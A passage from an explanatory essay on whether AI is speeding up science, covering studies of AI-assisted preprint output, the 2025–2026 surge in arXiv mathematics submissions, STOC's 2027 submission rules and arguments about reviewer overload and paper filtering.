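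These findings are weak evidence about GPT, Claude or Gemini, because most of the AI in the study is older, specialised machine learning, such as neural networks that classify images. The team found similar patterns in papers from 2023 onwards, but calls this analysis preliminary. The study's method also misses AI use that a title or abstract doesn't mention, so a biologist who had Claude write all the analysis code would usually count as a non-user.

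### Writing with AI in two million preprints

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines the use of general-purpose models. It covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 in three online archives: arXiv, which is mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, for biology; and SSRN, for social science and law. To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and recorded how its word choices differed from people's. They then looked for the same differences in newer abstracts and counted authors as AI users from the month of their first flagged paper.

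After that month, authors' output rose compared with similar non-users, by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The largest increases, of up to 89%, were among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases were 24% to 46%. This pattern suggests that AI helped a lot with writing in English. Such help lets researchers publish sooner but doesn't speed up the research behind the paper.

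AI also seems to have made good writing a less reliable sign of good research. Among papers with no sign of AI use, those with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR showed the same reversal. Editors can therefore no longer use polished prose to pick out promising work, though the reversal doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers were worse on average.

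The increases in output have a flaw similar to the one in the *Nature* study. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet point out that an author's months before the first flagged paper contain, by definition, no flagged papers, so they tend to be months with little output. Later months look busier by comparison. If a detector flags a share *p* of papers completely at random, output appears to rise by a factor of

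1 / (1 − *p*)

The *Science* team's detector flagged 14.7% of papers at its looser setting. Flagging papers at that rate would produce a rise of about 17% even if AI had no effect.

The reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), accepts that this problem is real but shows that it can't explain the whole increase. One new test identified LLM users from their 2023 papers and compared their output in early 2024 with early 2022, so the month of first use no longer mattered. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was. Another test, designed to underestimate the effect, found a rise of about 7%. The same tests found no rise in data from before ChatGPT.

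Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused even these smaller increases. A scientist with three finished projects to write up has a good reason to start using ChatGPT, but would have published more that year even without it.

### The surge since December 2025

The data in both studies end before agents were widely used. Contaldi (2026) uses more recent data and counts arXiv submissions, so it does not need to detect AI use. An AI agent collected and analysed the data and wrote the first draft under Contaldi's direction.

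Outside computer science, arXiv submissions grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's growth rate over three decades. So three years of chatbots had no visible effect on the total. This fits the *Science* team's smaller estimates better than its larger ones. If a fifth of authors had started using AI and each wrote 36% more, the total would have risen by about 7%. If each wrote 7% more, the total would have risen by only 1.4%, which would be very hard to detect.

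Growth then accelerated sharply between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work by themselves for long periods. Since December, submissions outside computer science have been 17% above their earlier trend. Mathematics papers more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, but quantitative biology papers fell below their trend.

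| Field | January–September 2025, growth on the year before | January–September 2026, growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Particle physics, theory | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Particle physics, experiment | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| Quantitative biology | 19.7% | −3.4% |

The difference between theoretical and experimental particle physics is the best evidence that AI caused the surge. Theorists and experimenters share conferences, funding and publishing habits, so a change in any of these should have affected both. AI agents can do much of a theorist's work but can't run a particle collider. The number of single-author papers in mathematics and materials physics also rose by 70% in a year, as one would expect if agents do work that used to require a colleague.

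arXiv has blamed the surge partly on a few people who submit very large numbers of papers. In mathematics, Contaldi found that two-thirds of the increase came from a larger number of authors. That doesn't necessarily mean newcomers, because the comparison uses one month from each year. If 1,000 mathematicians each publish every four months, about 250 of them appear in a given month. If they all start publishing every two months, about 500 do, although nobody has joined the field.

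In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes (Maruccia, 2026). Since 1 October it has limited each person to two new submissions a month. These rules will make future arXiv submission counts a poorer guide to how much people are writing.

### Pressure on review

More papers also mean more work for reviewers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions. If three members of the 99-person programme committee read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, though they can pass some to outside reviewers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

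STOC's committee expects many more mediocre papers, but that is only part of its concern. It says AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Some of the extra papers may therefore contain real advances whose authors can't explain them or answer questions at the conference. The 2027 rules try to deal with this:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
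- Authors must give their names, where previously reviewers didn't see them, and must post the paper publicly.
- They must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work and what is new in it.
- They may use AI, but must disclose any substantial use. Reviewers may use it too, if the authors agree.

The committee calls these rules experiments. The limit of five restricts the most prolific authors, but doesn't affect people who each submit one or two papers, even if there are many of them. ICLR allows up to 20 papers per author, but only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. That could prevent a surge of submissions from outsiders, but would also turn away good work by newcomers.

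### Can more papers slow a field down?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that producing papers faster can slow progress, and they partly blame career incentives. Universities judge researchers largely by how much they publish, because publications are easier to measure than progress. Researchers therefore favour projects that are sure to yield a paper. As papers multiply, unusual ideas become harder to notice, so working on them becomes even riskier. AI makes papers easier to produce and could strengthen every part of this cycle.

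They also expect more errors. Peer reviewers rarely examine the code behind a paper, and often can't. When researchers requested the code and data behind 204 papers in *Science*, only 44% of the requests got a response. One in five genetics papers had errors caused by Excel, which turned the names of some genes into dates. Those errors went unnoticed, and AI-written analysis code could do far more damage.

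Their third argument is that solving problems too quickly can drive researchers out of a field. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. Many interesting questions remained, but few people then learned enough to answer them. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI could have the same effect on a larger scale, though the Riemann proof has so far had the opposite effect.

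One reader replied that the essay, written in July 2025, assumes AI much like the models of that time, while the predictions it criticises are about far more capable systems. The results of 2026 make this reply more convincing for mathematics. But stronger models don't solve the problem of limited attention and could make it worse. For example, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced work in weeks that would take one person months to check.

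Whether extra papers help depends mainly on how well people can filter them. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 600 are sound, and AI raises this to 2,000, of which 800 are sound. The field now has 200 more sound papers, but a researcher who reads 100 papers at random will find about 40 sound ones instead of 60.

If an automated review then passes 95% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones, 1,000 papers remain, of which 760 are sound. The same reader now finds 76 sound papers, more than before AI. If the review passes 80% of the unsound papers instead, the reader finds only 44. Proof checkers are already good enough for this where authors supply formal proofs. STOC offered authors automated feedback on their submissions for the 2026 meeting. Most of science has no equivalent of a proof checker, and AI reviewers often miss the same errors as the models that wrote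 the paper.

Better search would also help readers find good work. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will direct even more attention to famous papers. But Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open more books and more recent, less-cited papers, compared with those who came from Google. Researchers who wrote with AI also cited slightly newer and less famous work. These shifts are small, but they are evidence that AI doesn't always narrow what scientists read.

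### Has any field visibly sped up?

The clearest change across whole fields associated with general-purpose models is the surge in submissions, which is a change in how many papers researchers produce. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for changes in the language of about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, including their vocabulary and density of technical terms, and concluded that scientific culture has been resilient. But a field could make discoveries twice as fast and still describe them in the same words, and the data end just as the surge began.

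Counting an outcome that a field cares about is better than counting papers. Hill and Stein counted protein structures and found almost no change in the rate of experimental work after AlphaFold. No comparable study of a laboratory science appears to exist for general-purpose models. In mathematics, the natural outcome to count is open problems solved, and the hundreds of solutions released since August are a strong sign of acceleration.

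The surge in mathematics papers could be used to test whether ordinary research has sped up too. Researchers could draw a few hundred papers at random from September 2025 and September 2026, remove the names and dates, and ask experts which are correct, new and worth knowing. The number of papers slightly more than doubled between those months, so the later month produced more good papers unless the share meeting all three criteria fell by more than half.
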